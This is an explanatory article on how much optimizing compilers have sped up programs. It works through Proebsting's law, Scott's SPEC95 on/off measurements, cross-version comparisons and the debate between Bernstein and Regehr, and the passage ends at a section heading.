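# How much faster optimizing compilers have made programs, and what that says about software that improves software

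## What is an optimizing compiler, and how is the speed it adds measured?

A compiler translates source code, the text that programmers write in a language such as C or Fortran, into machine code, the instructions that a processor executes. An optimizing compiler also rewrites the program so that it runs faster but produces the same results. The two best-known open-source examples are GCC and LLVM, whose front end for C and C++ is called Clang.

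Researchers have worked on compiler optimization since the 1950s. The best-known estimate of their progress is pessimistic. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting claimed that compiler advances double computing power only every 18 years, a gain of about 4% a year. This claim is known as Proebsting's law. Compilers are among the oldest software made solely to improve other software, so their record is evidence of how quickly such software gets better when people keep working on it. The same question now comes up about AI systems that write and tune the code of other AI systems.

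An optimizing compiler does not try to find the fastest possible version of a program. As Baziotis (2024) explains in *Common Misconceptions about Compilers*, a mainstream compiler first translates the program in a very simple way and then tries to improve the result. Finding the fastest version is difficult partly because nobody has an accurate model of how long code will take to run on a real processor. Baziotis cites goSLP, a research system that produced one kind of code that was provably the best according to its hardware model but could still run slower than LLVM's. LMU's course notes, *Code Improvement*, use that name because optimization in general is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can find the best version of every program.

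### One loop, four optimizations

Suppose a program holds a list of n start times, in seconds, and has to add the same number of hours to each one. A programmer might write this in C:

```c
int add(int a, int b) { return a + b; }

for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    end[i] = add(start[i], hours * (60 * 60));
```

Executed literally, every pass through the loop performs two multiplications, a call to the function `add`, an addition and a return.

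Constant folding is the simplest improvement. Both numbers in `60 * 60` are already in the source code, so the compiler does the multiplication itself and writes 3600 into the program.

That leaves `hours * 3600`, which has the same value on every pass. The compiler moves it out of the loop and calculates it once:

```c
int t = hours * 3600;
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    end[i] = add(start[i], t);
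```

The move is valid only if nothing inside the loop can change `hours`. If `hours` were a global variable, a write to `end[i]` might overwrite it, and the compiler would have to rule that out first.

Next, the compiler inlines the function, replacing the call to `add` with the body of `add`, so the line becomes `end[i] = start[i] + t`. This saves the jump to the function and back, but Baziotis argues that inlining helps far more by making other optimizations possible. His example is a division function that first checks whether the divisor is zero. Once the compiler has copied that function into a place where the divisor is always 3, it can delete the check and replace the division with a faster multiplication.

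In the loop above, inlining makes vectorization possible. Modern processors have instructions that apply one operation to several numbers at once (SIMD, for "single instruction, multiple data"). A common size handles eight ordinary integers, so the compiler rewrites the loop to load eight start times, add `t` to all of them with one instruction, store the eight results and move on to the next eight. An ordinary loop handles any left over. C allows `start` and `end` to overlap in memory, so the compiler may also need to add a test for overlap and keep the one-at-a-time version for when it occurs.

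After all four steps, the program performs one multiplication in total and one addition instruction for every eight elements. Real loops are rarely this easy to optimize. Kapoulkine's *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), a blog post that tests compilers on the graphics library meshoptimizer, reports that Clang 11 vectorized none of four short, simple loops and GCC 10 vectorized one.

### Keeping the results the same

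According to LMU's notes, a good optimization should be safe, meaning that the new code does the same thing as the old, and profitable, meaning that the new code is smaller or faster. Safety is the harder constraint, and it rules out some rewrites that are valid in ordinary algebra, where x + (y − z) equals (x + y) − z. LMU's example uses 8-bit integers in the Swift language, which can't exceed 127, with x = 70, y = 80 and z = 30. The first form gives 120, but the second stops the program because 70 + 80 is over the limit.

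Computers round numbers with a fractional part after each operation, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). When a loop sums a million such numbers, the compiler therefore has to add them in the order the programmer wrote, and may not split the work into eight running subtotals unless the programmer allows it. In GCC, the programmer can allow it with the -Ofast setting, which drops strict compliance with the language standard.

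### Optimization levels

Programmers usually control all this through a single setting, the optimization level. According to GCC's *Options That Control Optimization*, a chapter of the compiler's manual, the default is -O0, which is meant to keep compilation fast and debugging easy. At -O0 the compiler keeps each statement separate, so a programmer can halt the program between two statements, change a variable, and get exactly the result that the source code implies. The resulting code is slow because it keeps copying variables to and from memory.

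-O1 turns on optimizations that take less compile time, such as removing repeated calculations from loops. -O2 adds more than fifty further settings, including general function inlining and a cautious form of vectorization. -O3 adds thirteen more and vectorizes more freely, but it tends to add little speed over -O2. Baziotis cites a 2019 talk in which the computer scientist Emery Berger presented evidence of no statistically significant difference between the two in Clang, and calls the difference in GCC "not a big one".

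Optimization also makes programs take longer to compile. LLVM 11 compiled Kapoulkine's 8,500-line library in 0.27 seconds at -O0, 1.35 seconds at -O2 and 1.44 seconds at -O3.

### SPEC CPU: scoring a processor and its compiler together

Measuring how much faster a compiler makes programs requires choosing which programs to time. The usual choice is SPEC CPU, a series of benchmark suites from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, a non-profit founded in 1988 whose members include hardware and software vendors and universities. The current version, CPU 2026, was released in May 2026 (SPEC, 2026). Its 52 benchmarks are derived from 38 applications, most of them real programs that people use, such as the Python interpreter, the SQLite database, the chess engine Stockfish, an ocean model and a neural translation system. The compilers GCC and LLVM are also included, so a tester uses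 one compiler to compile another and then times the result.

SPEC distributes the benchmarks as source code, and the tester compiles them. A score therefore depends on the processor, the memory and the compiler. SPEC describes this as intentional.

Each score is the reference machine's running time divided by that of the machine under test, so higher is better. The reference machine is currently a Lenovo server with a processor from 2019. In SPEC's worked example, a program that plays the board game Othello took 37,556 seconds on the reference machine and 2,956.313 seconds on the machine under test, so the score is 37,556 / 2,956.313 = 12.70. A second family of scores, SPECrate, runs several copies at once and multiplies the ratio by the number of copies. The overall result is the geometric mean of the n individual ratios, which is the nth root of their product.

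The geometric mean has a convenient property. When one system's score is divided by another's, the reference times cancel:

score of A / score of B = ((time of B on program 1 / time of A on program 1) × … × (time of B on program n / time of A on program n))^(1/n)

The choice of reference machine therefore does not affect how two systems compare. If A and B are the same computer with two different compilers, the quotient measures only the difference between the compilers.

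The property holds only within one version of the suite. CPU 2017, the previous version, has 43 benchmarks and a different reference machine, and SPEC offers no formula for converting scores between the two versions. Comparing old and new published scores therefore cannot show how compilers have progressed over decades.

SPEC publishes two kinds of score, base and peak, which differ in how much the tester may tune the compilation. For a base score, the tester must compile all the programs of one language in a suite with the same flags (compiler settings) in the same order. For a peak score, the tester may choose flags for each program separately. Peak also permits feedback-directed optimization, in which the tester builds the program, runs it on a training input to record which parts do the most work, and rebuilds it using that record. SPEC intends base to reflect the speed available to a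 user who cares about performance but does not want to tune every program. A published result must include a base score, but peak is optional.

Base and peak scores both require correct output, usually within a tolerance. Even the base rules let the compiler reorder arithmetic on fractional numbers, which strict C does not allow. SPEC also bans "benchmark specials", optimizations fitted so narrowly to a SPEC program that they would not help other software.

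### Two ways to measure progress

A single SPEC score cannot show how much of the speed came from the compiler. To measure that, researchers have to vary the compiler's contribution while keeping something else fixed, and they have done this in two ways.

The first measure is the on/off ratio, a program's speed when compiled with optimization divided by its speed when compiled without it, with both versions run on the same machine. It needs only one compiler, and it shows how much speed all of that compiler's optimizations together add today.

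The second method is the cross-version comparison. The tester compiles the same programs with an old and a new release of one compiler, at the same optimization level, and runs both sets on the same machine. The difference in speed is what a user gains by upgrading, which is also what the compiler's developers added between the two releases.

Kapoulkine's timings happen to contain both. This is how long one algorithm in his library, which simplifies 3D shapes, took to run when compiled by two releases of LLVM about ten years apart:

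| | LLVM 2.7 (2010) | LLVM 11 (2020) | Old time / new time |
|---|---|---|---|
| -O0 | 761 ms | 741 ms | 1.03 |
| -O2 | 379 ms | 325 ms | 1.17 |
| On/off ratio | 2.01 | 2.28 | |

Reading down the columns gives the on/off ratios, and reading across the -O2 row gives the cross-version result, a 17% gain in speed. The two designs disagree slightly about the decade. The on/off ratio rose by only about 14%, because the newer compiler also produced somewhat better code at -O0, and an on/off ratio leaves out any improvement that reaches both builds. (Kapoulkine says himself that the exercise is not rigorous, and the library's code was already carefully tuned by hand, so these numbers serve here as an illustration.)

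Scott (2001), in a University of Virginia report with the same title as Kapoulkine's post, lists this among the weaknesses of the on/off design. Even at -O0, the compiler in his test simplified short sequences of instructions and chose the more efficient of alternative instructions. GCC likewise replaces `60 * 60` with 3600 at every optimization level. An "unoptimized" build from a modern compiler is therefore better than what the earliest compilers produced, so the on/off ratio understates the total gain. Scott's other reservations, about the choice of programs, the choice of vendor, and skill in setting the flags, apply equally to cross-version tests.

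Cross-version tests are hard to run because old compilers stop working. Kapoulkine wanted to start from LLVM 1.0, but it crashed on one of his source files, so he used the first release whose Clang could compile C++. An old compiler also cannot generate processor instructions introduced after its release, so part of any measured gain may come from the newer compiler's support for newer hardware.

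Comparing neighbouring releases avoids most of this, though the differences become tiny. For example, jia.je's *SPEC INT 2026 Intel i9 12900KS O3 GCC 15* gives an estimated base score of 5.14 for the CPU 2026 integer programs, and the matching page for GCC 16 gives 5.17. Both runs were unofficial and used -O3 on the same model of Intel processor. The 0.6% gain is too small to rely on from one set of runs. Results for individual programs varied more, with a data-compression program running about 6% faster with the newer compiler and a code-checking program about 3% slower.

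### From a speedup to a doubling time

Speedups measured over different spans of years need a common unit, and the usual one is the doubling time. If speed grows by a constant fraction g each year, then after t years it has multiplied by (1 + g)^t. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for t gives

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For small rates this is close to 70 divided by the yearly percentage.

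| Yearly gain | Doubling time | Speed after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 70 years | 1.10 times |
| 2% | about 35 years | 1.22 times |
| 4% | about 18 years | 1.48 times |
| 50% | about 1.7 years | 58 times |

When yearly gains are small, a small measurement error greatly changes the estimated doubling time. If a test measures a yearly gain of 1% when the true gain is 2%, the estimate is about 70 years instead of 35. Yet over a decade, the two rates produce final speeds that differ by only about a tenth, which is less than the spread between programs in most benchmark sets.

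When a test yields a speedup R over T years, the equivalent formula for the doubling time is T × ln 2 / ln R. The shape-simplifying algorithm's 17% gain over roughly ten and a half years gives a doubling time of about 47 years for that one algorithm. In a cross-version comparison, T is the time between the two compilers' release dates. An on/off ratio involves no earlier compiler, so converting it into a yearly rate requires deciding when optimization research began. For instance, a ratio of 8 is three doublings, which means one every 15 years over 45 years of research, or one every 20 years over 60.

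## What does Proebsting's law claim, and what did its author conclude?

Proebsting stated his law as "Compiler Advances Double Computing Power Every 18 Years". Scott cites a short page on Proebsting's Microsoft Research website as its source. The blog post *Yannis' Law and Proebsting's law* reproduces the argument from that page.

### Where the 18 years come from

Proebsting began with an experiment anyone could run, which was to measure how many times faster some benchmark programs run when a state-of-the-art compiler's optimizations are turned on. He treated that ratio as everything compiler optimization had ever contributed to the speed of those programs.

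He did not report running the experiment. Instead he assumed that the ratio was about 4 for typical real programs, and that people had been working on compiler optimization for about 36 years. Since 4 is 2 × 2, optimization had doubled speed twice in 36 years, or once every 18:

doubling time = 36 × ln 2 / ln 4 = 18 years

yearly gain = 2^(1/18) − 1 = 3.9%

Proebsting rounded this to 4% a year and compared it with hardware gains, which he put at roughly 60% a year, enough to double speed about every 18 months.

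Under the law, a gain of 3.9% a year makes programs about 2.6 times as fast over 25 years (2^(25/18)). Scott similarly says that a program compiled by a 25-year-old optimizing compiler should run about 2.5 times slower than one compiled by a modern compiler. Kapoulkine takes the law to mean that someone who upgrades their compiler every 18 years should see their code run twice as fast on the same machine.

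Both inputs are rough guesses. Scott dates the start of research on optimizing compilers to 1955, which would make the field 43 years old in 1998 instead of 36. The table shows how the doubling time varies across both spans and several on/off ratios.

| Assumed on/off ratio | Doubling time over 36 years of research | Doubling time over 43 years of research |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 years | 43 years |
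| 3 | 23 years | 27 years |
| 4 | 18 years | 22 years |
| 8 | 12 years | 14 years |

The 18-year figure could easily have been 12 or 27, but the yearly gain ranges only from 1.6% to 5.9% across the whole table, far below 60%. To keep pace with 60% a year for 36 years, compilers would have needed an on/off ratio of about 22 million.

A less obvious but more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the gain was spread evenly over the whole period, while an on/off ratio doesn't show when the gains arrived. If the first ten years of research had made programs 3 times faster and the next 26 years had added only a further third, the ratio would still be 4 and the formula would still give a doubling time of 18 years. But the recent rate would be 1.1% a year, with a doubling time of about 63 years. Someone deciding whether to upgrade a compiler or fund more optimization research needs to know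 the recent rate, which Proebsting's experiment can't measure.

### How seriously Proebsting meant it

Scott writes that the constants 4 and 36 "were chosen to yield" 18 years, so that the law would echo the 18 months of Moore's law. He gives no source, but the claim is plausible given how neatly the numbers come out. In *Yannis's Law* (2003), the computer scientist Yannis Smaragdakis describes Proebsting's law as intended to provoke rather than to predict. The tone of Proebsting's page supports this reading. He calls his own claim "depressing" and ends the derivation with "QED" after assuming both of the numbers he needed.

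So Proebsting's 18 years is best read as a rough figure. His argument was still serious. It needs only the premise that compilers improve far more slowly than hardware, and that holds in every row of the table above.

### From optimization to productivity

Proebsting concluded that compiler optimization work "makes only marginal contributions". He wrote that programming language research should perhaps concentrate on something else, and that programmer productivity might be a more fruitful subject. He did not estimate how fast productivity was growing.

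In 2003 Smaragdakis estimated, in the same spirit, how much programmer productivity had grown. His example was the KWIC index, a small program that lists every circular shift of each line of a text in alphabetical order. In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas had written that a good programmer could produce it in a week or two. Smaragdakis thought a good programmer in 2003 should need no more than an hour or two. That is an improvement by a factor of about 40 in 31 years, or a doubling roughly every six years, three times as fast as Proebsting's figure for compilers.

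The evidence is thin, because it compares Parnas's guess with Smaragdakis's on one small exercise, and nobody timed the work. Smaragdakis's explanation of the gain still bears on Proebsting's advice. He credits reusable software, better tools, languages and education, but also faster machines, which let programmers ignore low-level overheads and accept slightly less efficient solutions. By that reasoning, anything that makes programs faster, including a compiler, gives programmers more room to trade speed for productivity.

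### Pugh and Robison

Bill Pugh, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, gave two replies to Proebsting in *Is Code Optimization (Research) Relevant?*, which Scott summarizes. One is that nobody is going to forgo a speedup of 3.3 when it is available. (That is also the average on/off ratio that Scott measured for integer programs.)

This is surely true, but Proebsting was asking how fast optimizers are improving, not how much they are worth today. Programmers in 1998 already had the factor of 3.3 and would have kept it if optimization research had stopped, so its value is no reason to spend more on that research.

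Pugh's other reply concerns research. He argues that work on optimization remains relevant when it helps programmers to be productive, for example by letting them use high-level language constructs without slowing their programs. The function `add` in the previous section's loop is a small example, since calling it took no extra time once the compiler had inlined it. If Pugh is right, Proebsting's two subjects, optimization and productivity, aren't competing. Part of the benefit of a better optimizer is then that people can write simpler code, which a benchmark with fixed source code doesn't measure.

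Arch Robison, who worked on commercial C++ compilers, looked instead at which optimizations reach users. The blog post *Language Optimisations vs Domain-Specific Optimisations* (2005) quotes part of the abstract of his paper *The Impact of Economics on Compiler Optimization*. Robison compares optimizations to poetry because people write many more of them than commercial compilers publish. Many interesting optimizations help too few customers to justify their cost in a general-purpose compiler, and a special compiler for those customers would also cost too much.

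Suppose a new optimization doubles the speed of one kind of fluid simulation. The vendor has to write it, test it against everything else the compiler does, and maintain it for as long as the product exists. Other customers get no benefit and may get slower compilation and more bugs, so the vendor may sensibly leave it out.

To judge compiler research as a whole from a vendor's compiler, Scott had to assume that vendors build the best research ideas into their products. According to Robison, vendors leave many of these ideas out for commercial reasons. If so, a low on/off ratio partly reflects what vendors found worth selling, and researchers may have discovered a good deal more than users received.

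Robison proposed getting around the problem by letting programmers add optimizations themselves. In *Re: Problems with Hardware, Languages, and Compilers*, a message to the comp.compilers newsgroup, he reported that some users of his company's compiler were already doing so with C++ templates, which let a library run calculations during compilation. These users were in effect writing optimizers for their own fields. In his abstract, he calls this an accidental and imperfect version of the idea.

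### Bernstein's case that optimizing compilers are dying

In April 2015 the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein gave a much more hostile assessment, *The death of optimizing compilers*, at the European software conference ETAPS (Bernstein 2015). He argued that programs increasingly consist of hot code and cold code, and that general-purpose optimizers are of little use for either. Hot code is the small part that takes up most of the running time, and specialists tune it by hand or with tools built for the purpose. Cold code is nearly everything else, and it runs so rarely that optimizing it isn't worthwhile.

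Bernstein explains the split with illustrative timings for a program that displays a file. On an old processor it spends 400 ms opening the file, 800 ms displaying it and 400 ms cleaning up. When processors become twice as fast, the user displays a bigger file, so the display still takes 800 ms while the other two steps shrink to 200 ms each. After another doubling and a still bigger file, those steps take 100 ms each. The display has grown from half of the running time to 80% of it, although nobody has changed the program.

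Suppose an expert has written the display code by hand, so the compiler can affect only the rest. An optimizer that made the rest four times faster would cut the total time from 1,600 ms to 1,000 ms on the old machine, but only from 1,000 ms to 850 ms on the newest. The saving is smaller because the rest takes up a smaller share of the total time on the newest machine.

Bernstein argues against leaving the hot code to compilers too, because they can't optimize it well enough. He points to his encryption algorithm ChaCha20, which the internet company Cloudflare ran on its servers in a version written by hand in assembly language, the human-readable form of machine code. He also cites the developer of LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the Lua language, who said in 2011 that even the most advanced C compilers couldn't match a hand-written interpreter loop. In the talk's abstract, which is reproduced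 in a blog post also called *The Death of Optimizing Compilers* (2015), Bernstein describes general-purpose compilers as "falling farther and farther behind the actual capabilities of modern processors". He blames hardware changes such as vector instructions, multiple cores and layered memory, which have made real machines less and less like the simple machine that C programmers write for.

These examples show that experts can beat compilers on particular hot loops. The case against optimizers also requires evidence of how much of the world's computing time goes into such loops, which the examples don't provide.

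### The answers to Bernstein

About two years later, the compiler researcher John Regehr wrote a rebuttal, *Compiler Optimizations are Awesome*. Regehr accepts that plenty of hot code deserves hand-tuning and that plenty of cold code gains little from an optimizing compiler, but objects that a great deal of code lies in between. People who can tune code well are scarce and expensive, and the code they write costs more to maintain. If a compiler makes everything 50% faster, much less code needs their attention.

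He adds two benefits unrelated to hot loops. Optimization makes programs smaller, which matters for the many computers embedded in other devices, where storage is limited. He also expects programmers to write most future software in higher-level languages than C, which depend on an optimizer to remove their layers of abstraction, much as Pugh had argued.

The factual dispute is whether programs have flat profiles, meaning their running time is spread over many functions instead of concentrated in a few. Bernstein says flat profiles are "already dead for most programs". In the comments under Regehr's post, Svilen Kanev, whose team collected performance data across Google's computers, says the opposite about Google and refers to a published sample. Another commenter reads the same data as showing that about 400 functions account for 80% of the time. A third replies that mature code is bound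 to have a flat profile, because programmers have already found and fixed its hot spots, and that Bernstein may be describing newer code.

That last point is fair as an explanation, but Bernstein's conclusion still doesn't follow. Once programmers have removed the obvious hot spots, hundreds of functions remain that each take a fraction of a percent of the running time. Few organizations would pay experts to rewrite all of them in assembly language, but a compiler can work on every one at each build. Google's programs aren't typical, so evidence about them can't show what most programs look like, but they do use a great deal of computing time, which is what matters here.

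Another person who had attended the talk objected in the same comments that Bernstein's proposed remedy was itself a compiler. Bernstein wanted tools that would generate machine code from experts' higher-level descriptions of fast loops. His LuaJIT example also comes from inside an optimizing compiler. On this reading, Bernstein was arguing for more specialized compilers under closer human control, which is similar to what Robison had suggested.

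One can accept most of Bernstein's description and still defend optimizing compilers. Programmers often can't tell in advance which code will take much of the running time, and a program that was fast enough last year can become too slow when it has to process ten times as much data. An optimizer that runs on all the code lets programmers put off investigating what is slow.

### What a slow rate is worth

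Regehr's last argument is economic. Companies spend a lot of money on hardware and programmers to make code run faster, while perhaps a few thousand people work on compiler optimization and nearly everyone benefits. This mixes the two questions again, because the benefit includes gains that researchers made decades ago, which users would keep even if those few thousand people stopped work tomorrow. The work being done now should be judged by what it adds to those gains.

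Even at Proebsting's rate, compiler improvements can save a lot of money. If a company spends $1 billion a year on computing, and that bill is proportional to running time, code that runs 3.9% faster saves it nearly $40 million a year without anyone rewriting a program. Proebsting called the contribution marginal because he was comparing it with hardware gains, but the saving looks large compared with the cost of a compiler team.

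Whether an optimization is worth developing also depends on who pays for the compiler team. Robison was writing from the position of a compiler vendor, which doesn't receive its customers' savings. One commenter on Regehr's post points out that Google, Apple and others now in effect fund GCC and LLVM, and develop what their own programs need. Regehr thinks Robison's argument still applies, though this money distorts the picture somewhat. An optimization that no vendor could have sold may pay for itself many times over at a company that runs the affected program on thousands of machines.

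Some compiler work also never appears as a rise in the on/off ratio. In *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers*, Nuno Lopes and Regehr say that compilers will increasingly have to reduce code bloat, remove the costs of abstraction and exploit new instruction sets, because software is growing, languages are becoming higher-level and processors are no longer gaining clock speed. A team that does this well may only hold the ratio at 4 while programs and processors change. By Proebsting's measure, that team has achieved nothing since the ratio first reached 4, but without its work new software on new machines would run closer to unoptimized speed.

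## What did the test that Proebsting proposed find?

Kevin Scott ran the test that Proebsting had proposed. His 2001 report, *On Proebsting's Law*, gives on/off ratios for 17 programs on a Digital workstation with a 600 MHz Alpha processor. On average, optimization made integer programs 3.3 times faster and floating-point programs, which calculate with fractional numbers, 8.1 times faster. Scott concluded that the law "is probably true".

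### How Scott set up the test

Scott used the SPEC CPU suites of the time, SPECint95 and SPECfp95. The eight integer programs are in C and include a compiler, a Lisp interpreter and a program that plays the board game go. The floating-point programs are in Fortran, and most simulate something physical, such as turbulence, plasma or the spread of pollutants.

He measured the unoptimized speeds himself, compiling the programs with -O0 and averaging three runs. For the optimized speeds, he used the peak scores that the manufacturer had reported for a nearly identical machine, because getting the most out of an optimizer requires choosing settings carefully, and a vendor has a strong incentive to do that.

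Digital certainly made it. For the integer suite, SPEC (1997) lists different settings for each of the eight programs, and all eight builds used feedback-directed optimization. This is much more than a programmer gets by typing -O2. Digital's overall peak score was 18.4, against a base score of 16.0, and if Scott had used the base scores his integer average would have been 2.9 instead of 3.3. (The tuning didn't always work. The image-compression program ran slightly slower at peak than at base.)

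### The ratios

These are all of Scott's on/off ratios, from largest to smallest:

| Integer program | Ratio | Floating-point program | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| m88ksim | 5.0 | applu | 17.3 |
| compress | 3.8 | mgrid | 16.9 |
| go | 3.7 | turb3d | 9.0 |
| vortex | 3.6 | apsi | 6.8 |
| gcc | 2.8 | swim | 5.9 |
| ijpeg | 2.8 | fpppp | 5.3 |
| perl | 2.5 | tomcatv | 4.6 |
| li | 2.4 | hydro2d | 3.8 |
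| | | su2cor | 3.5 |
| **Mean** | **3.3** | **Mean** | **8.1** |
| **Standard deviation** | **0.9** | **Standard deviation** | **5.4** |

Optimization helped the Lisp interpreter, li, the least, cutting its running time from about 280 seconds to 115. The biggest gain was for applu, which solves differential equations and went from about an hour to three and a half minutes.

Scott had expected scientific programs to gain more. They spend most of their time in loops over arrays, where a compiler can remove work that would otherwise be repeated on every pass. An interpreter instead spends its time working out what to do next. Dean (1971), in *Optimization Techniques for FORTRAN IV (G and H) Programs*, a guide for NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, had already told readers to expect larger gains from the optimizing compiler in programs with more loops and deeper nesting.

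Programming language may also explain part of the gap, because Scott's two averages differ in language as well as in the kind of program. According to *SPEC95 Retires SPEC92* (Case, 1995), SPEC kept its floating-point suite entirely in Fortran partly because people had been working on optimizing floating-point code in Fortran for 40 years, while C compiler writers had only recently begun to take it seriously.

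### Yearly rates and doubling times

To convert the speedup into a rate, Scott counted from 1955, which gives 45 years of compiler research, and also from the mid-1960s, which gives about 35. If the starting date is 1955, the 3.3-fold speedup for integer programs means a doubling time of 45 × ln 2 / ln 3.3, or 26 years.

| Programs and average | Ratio | From 1955 (45 years) | From the mid-1960s (35 years) |
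|---|---|---|---|
| Integer, arithmetic mean | 3.3 | 2.7% a year, doubling in 26 years | 3.5% a year, doubling in 20 years |
| Floating-point, arithmetic mean | 8.1 | 4.8% a year, doubling in 15 years | 6.2% a year, doubling in 12 years |
| Floating-point, geometric mean | 6.9 | 4.4% a year, doubling in 16 years | 5.7% a year, doubling in 13 years |

Scott's printed rates differ slightly from these, but not enough to matter. For integer programs he gives 2.8% and 3.6% a year, which are correct for periods of 44 and 34 years, so he may have counted up to 1999.

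His floating-point figures are odder, because they are inconsistent. He reports a gain of 4.9% a year and a doubling every 16 years, but speed that grows by 4.9% a year doubles in 14.5 years. The 4.9% matches the arithmetic mean speedup of 8.1 times over 44 years, while the 16 years matches the geometric mean, which he never mentions in his report.

Scott also writes that the reality is "somewhat grimmer" than Proebsting supposed. That is true of the integer programs, whose doubling time of 26 years is well over Proebsting's 18, but the floating-point programs' was less than 18 years on either average. All 17 programs together have a geometric mean speedup of 4.8, or a doubling time of 20 years counting from 1955. That is surprisingly close to Proebsting's figure, which he derived from two guesses.

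### How much the floating-point figure depends on two programs

The geometric mean is the better average here because a doubling time is calculated from the number of doublings, and the geometric mean matches their average. Suppose optimization makes one program 2 times faster and another 32 times faster. Those speedups are one doubling and five doublings, an average of three, which gives a factor of 8, the geometric mean. The arithmetic mean is 17, or about four doublings.

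Optimization doubled the speed of Scott's floating-point programs an average of 2.8 times over 45 years, or about once every 16 years. The type of average barely matters for the integer programs, because their speedups are close together, with a geometric mean of 3.2.

Two of the nine floating-point programs, applu and mgrid, raise the average. Both have ratios near 17, and none of the other seven is above 9. Without applu and mgrid, the geometric mean falls from 6.9 to 5.3 and the doubling time from 1955 rises to 19 years. The ratio for applu is also imprecise. Scott printed its unoptimized score as 0.6, so the true score could be anything from 0.55 to 0.65 and the ratio anything from 16 to 19.

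Scott's table includes nine of the ten SPECfp95 programs. It omits wave5, a plasma simulation for which SPEC (1997) lists a peak score of 27.8. Scott doesn't explain the omission.

A bigger problem is that the floating-point test compared builds from different compilers. Scott made his -O0 builds with the GNU Fortran compiler. Digital had made the optimized builds with its own Fortran compiler and KAP, a separate product that restructures Fortran source code before compilation. Each ratio therefore combines the effect of optimization with the effect of KAP and any difference between how the GNU and Digital compilers translate a program with optimization off.

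The GNU baseline is somewhat suspect. Applu scored 0.6, which means it ran more slowly on a 600 MHz Alpha than on SPEC's 40 MHz reference machine. If Digital's compiler would have produced faster code at -O0, the ratio of 17.3 is too high, but Scott didn't test it, and its code might have been just as slow. The comparison is fairer for the integer programs, because both sets of builds used Digital's C compiler, though in slightly different versions.

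### What counts as unoptimized?

All of these rates use -O0 code from the late 1990s as a stand-in for the code that compilers produced when research began. Scott knew that his C compiler still improved code in two ways at -O0, which makes the ratio too low, but he replied that both techniques were old. One was in print by 1965, and versions of the other date from the late 1950s. Even if the count starts in the mid-1960s, integer programs gained only 3.6% a year by his figures.

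This defence is fair but incomplete. If the baseline includes early techniques, it makes sense to count only the years after those techniques appeared. But the defence also assumes that Digital's compiler applied them no better than a 1965 compiler would have, and Scott had no such compiler to compare it with.

The history of Fortran suggests an error in the other direction. IBM's first Fortran compiler, released in 1957, was very different from -O0. John Backus, who led the project, had to persuade programmers who doubted that a compiler could compete with hand-written code. Backus and Heising (1964) recalled that the team's focus on efficiency often made compilation a significant portion of a program's total running time. A message on a Unix history mailing list, TUHS (2017), quotes Backus's later account that the team was "often astonished" by how the compiler had transformed calculations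 of array positions.

A modern compiler at -O0 makes no such effort. For some Fortran loops, it may well produce worse code than IBM's compiler would have produced for the same processor. If so, part of Scott's floating-point ratio reflects a speedup that compilers already provided in 1957.

An error of either kind could change the answer a good deal. If -O0 code is twice as fast as the right historical baseline, the integer gain is 6.6 instead of 3.3, which works out to 4.3% a year from 1955, or a doubling every 17 years. If -O0 code is half as fast as the baseline, the gain is 1.65, or 1.1% a year, and the doubling time is 62 years. Both rates are far below the 60% a year that Scott cites for hardware, but they are too far apart to show whether Proebsting's 18 years is right.

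Lopes and Regehr argue in *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* (2018) that comparing optimized with unoptimized code over time is an "obvious but wrong way" to examine Proebsting's law, because "unoptimized" has no objective meaning. Each compiler's developers decide what the unoptimized setting, -O0, does, and they can change it from one release to the next.

In Kapoulkine's timings, also published under the title *On Proebsting's Law*, his algorithm for decompressing lists of numbers is a starker example than his shape-simplifying one. Between LLVM 2.7 and LLVM 11, its running time at -O2 fell from 5.1 to 4.6 milliseconds, making it 11% faster. At -O0 it fell from 21.3 to 18.9 milliseconds, a slightly larger percentage gain. The on/off ratio therefore fell from 4.2 to 4.1, even though ten years of work on LLVM had made the optimized code faster.

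The ratio also depends on which compiler the tester uses. MacTech, a magazine for Macintosh programmers, published timings of a small matrix program in Fortran. With a Macintosh compiler, full optimization made the program less than 2% faster. On a MicroVAX, a small Digital computer, optimization made it 1.7 times as fast. This is only one small program, but Scott's results also come from only one vendor's optimizers.

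Hardware can also shift the baseline. The Computational Complexity blog post *Moore's Law of Code Optimization* (2015) relays the objection that some compiler optimizations eventually move into the hardware. For example, a processor that reorders instructions itself does so for -O0 code too, which shrinks the on/off ratio even though programs still benefit from the reordering.

### One total for 45 years

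Like Proebsting, Scott spread one total evenly over the whole period, but the evidence on Fortran's early decades suggests that progress was far from uniform.

IBM's 1957 compiler was strong, but not all of its successors were as good. One contributor to the comp.compilers newsgroup wrote that optimization in other Fortran compilers, including IBM's for Fortran IV, was relatively minimal until the mid to late 1960s. Henry Spencer replied that, according to Backus, IBM had tried to make a single compiler generate fast code, give better diagnostics and compile quickly. Backus had argued for two separate compilers and lost. If this account is right, some users saw compilers get worse for several years.

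By 1971 things had improved again. Dean wrote that recompiling a program with IBM's optimizing compiler, FORTRAN H, at its highest setting would save 25–30% of the running time on average, making the program 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. He measured this against whatever his readers were already running, not against an -O0 build, so comparing his figure with Scott's 8.1 doesn't show how much compilers improved between 1971 and the late 1990s.

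Dean's advice to programmers is more useful, because it shows which jobs compilers could already do. He told readers not to bother removing repeated calculations of an array position by hand, since the compiler already did the calculation only once. But he told them to copy small functions into the code that called them. In one production program, a function that added up a short list of terms took nearly 40% of the running time, and writing the sum out in the calling routine saved all of that time. Later compilers did this automatically, and a program like that one would have gained most of its speed in the year its compiler began doing so.

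So Scott's 2.7% a year doesn't show how fast integer programs were still improving when he wrote. Measuring that requires comparing compiler versions, which Lopes and Regehr consider the obvious experiment, though a difficult one over long periods. They suspect that 4% a year "likely overstates" the gains from compiler optimization, but they offer no measurement of their own. Kapoulkine's informal comparison also suggests smaller gains, since most of his programs ran only 10–20% faster with a compiler ten years newer.

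## How much faster is code from a new compiler than from an old one?

Comparing an old release of a compiler with a new one avoids the arbitrary -O0 baseline and shows what recent work on optimization has added. Few people have run such tests over long spans, and most of the tests are small or informal. In most of them, code compiled at ordinary settings gets 1–2% faster a year, compared with the 4% or so that Proebsting's law predicts. At 1–2% a year, speed would double every 35 to 70 years.

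### GCC from 2003 to 2010

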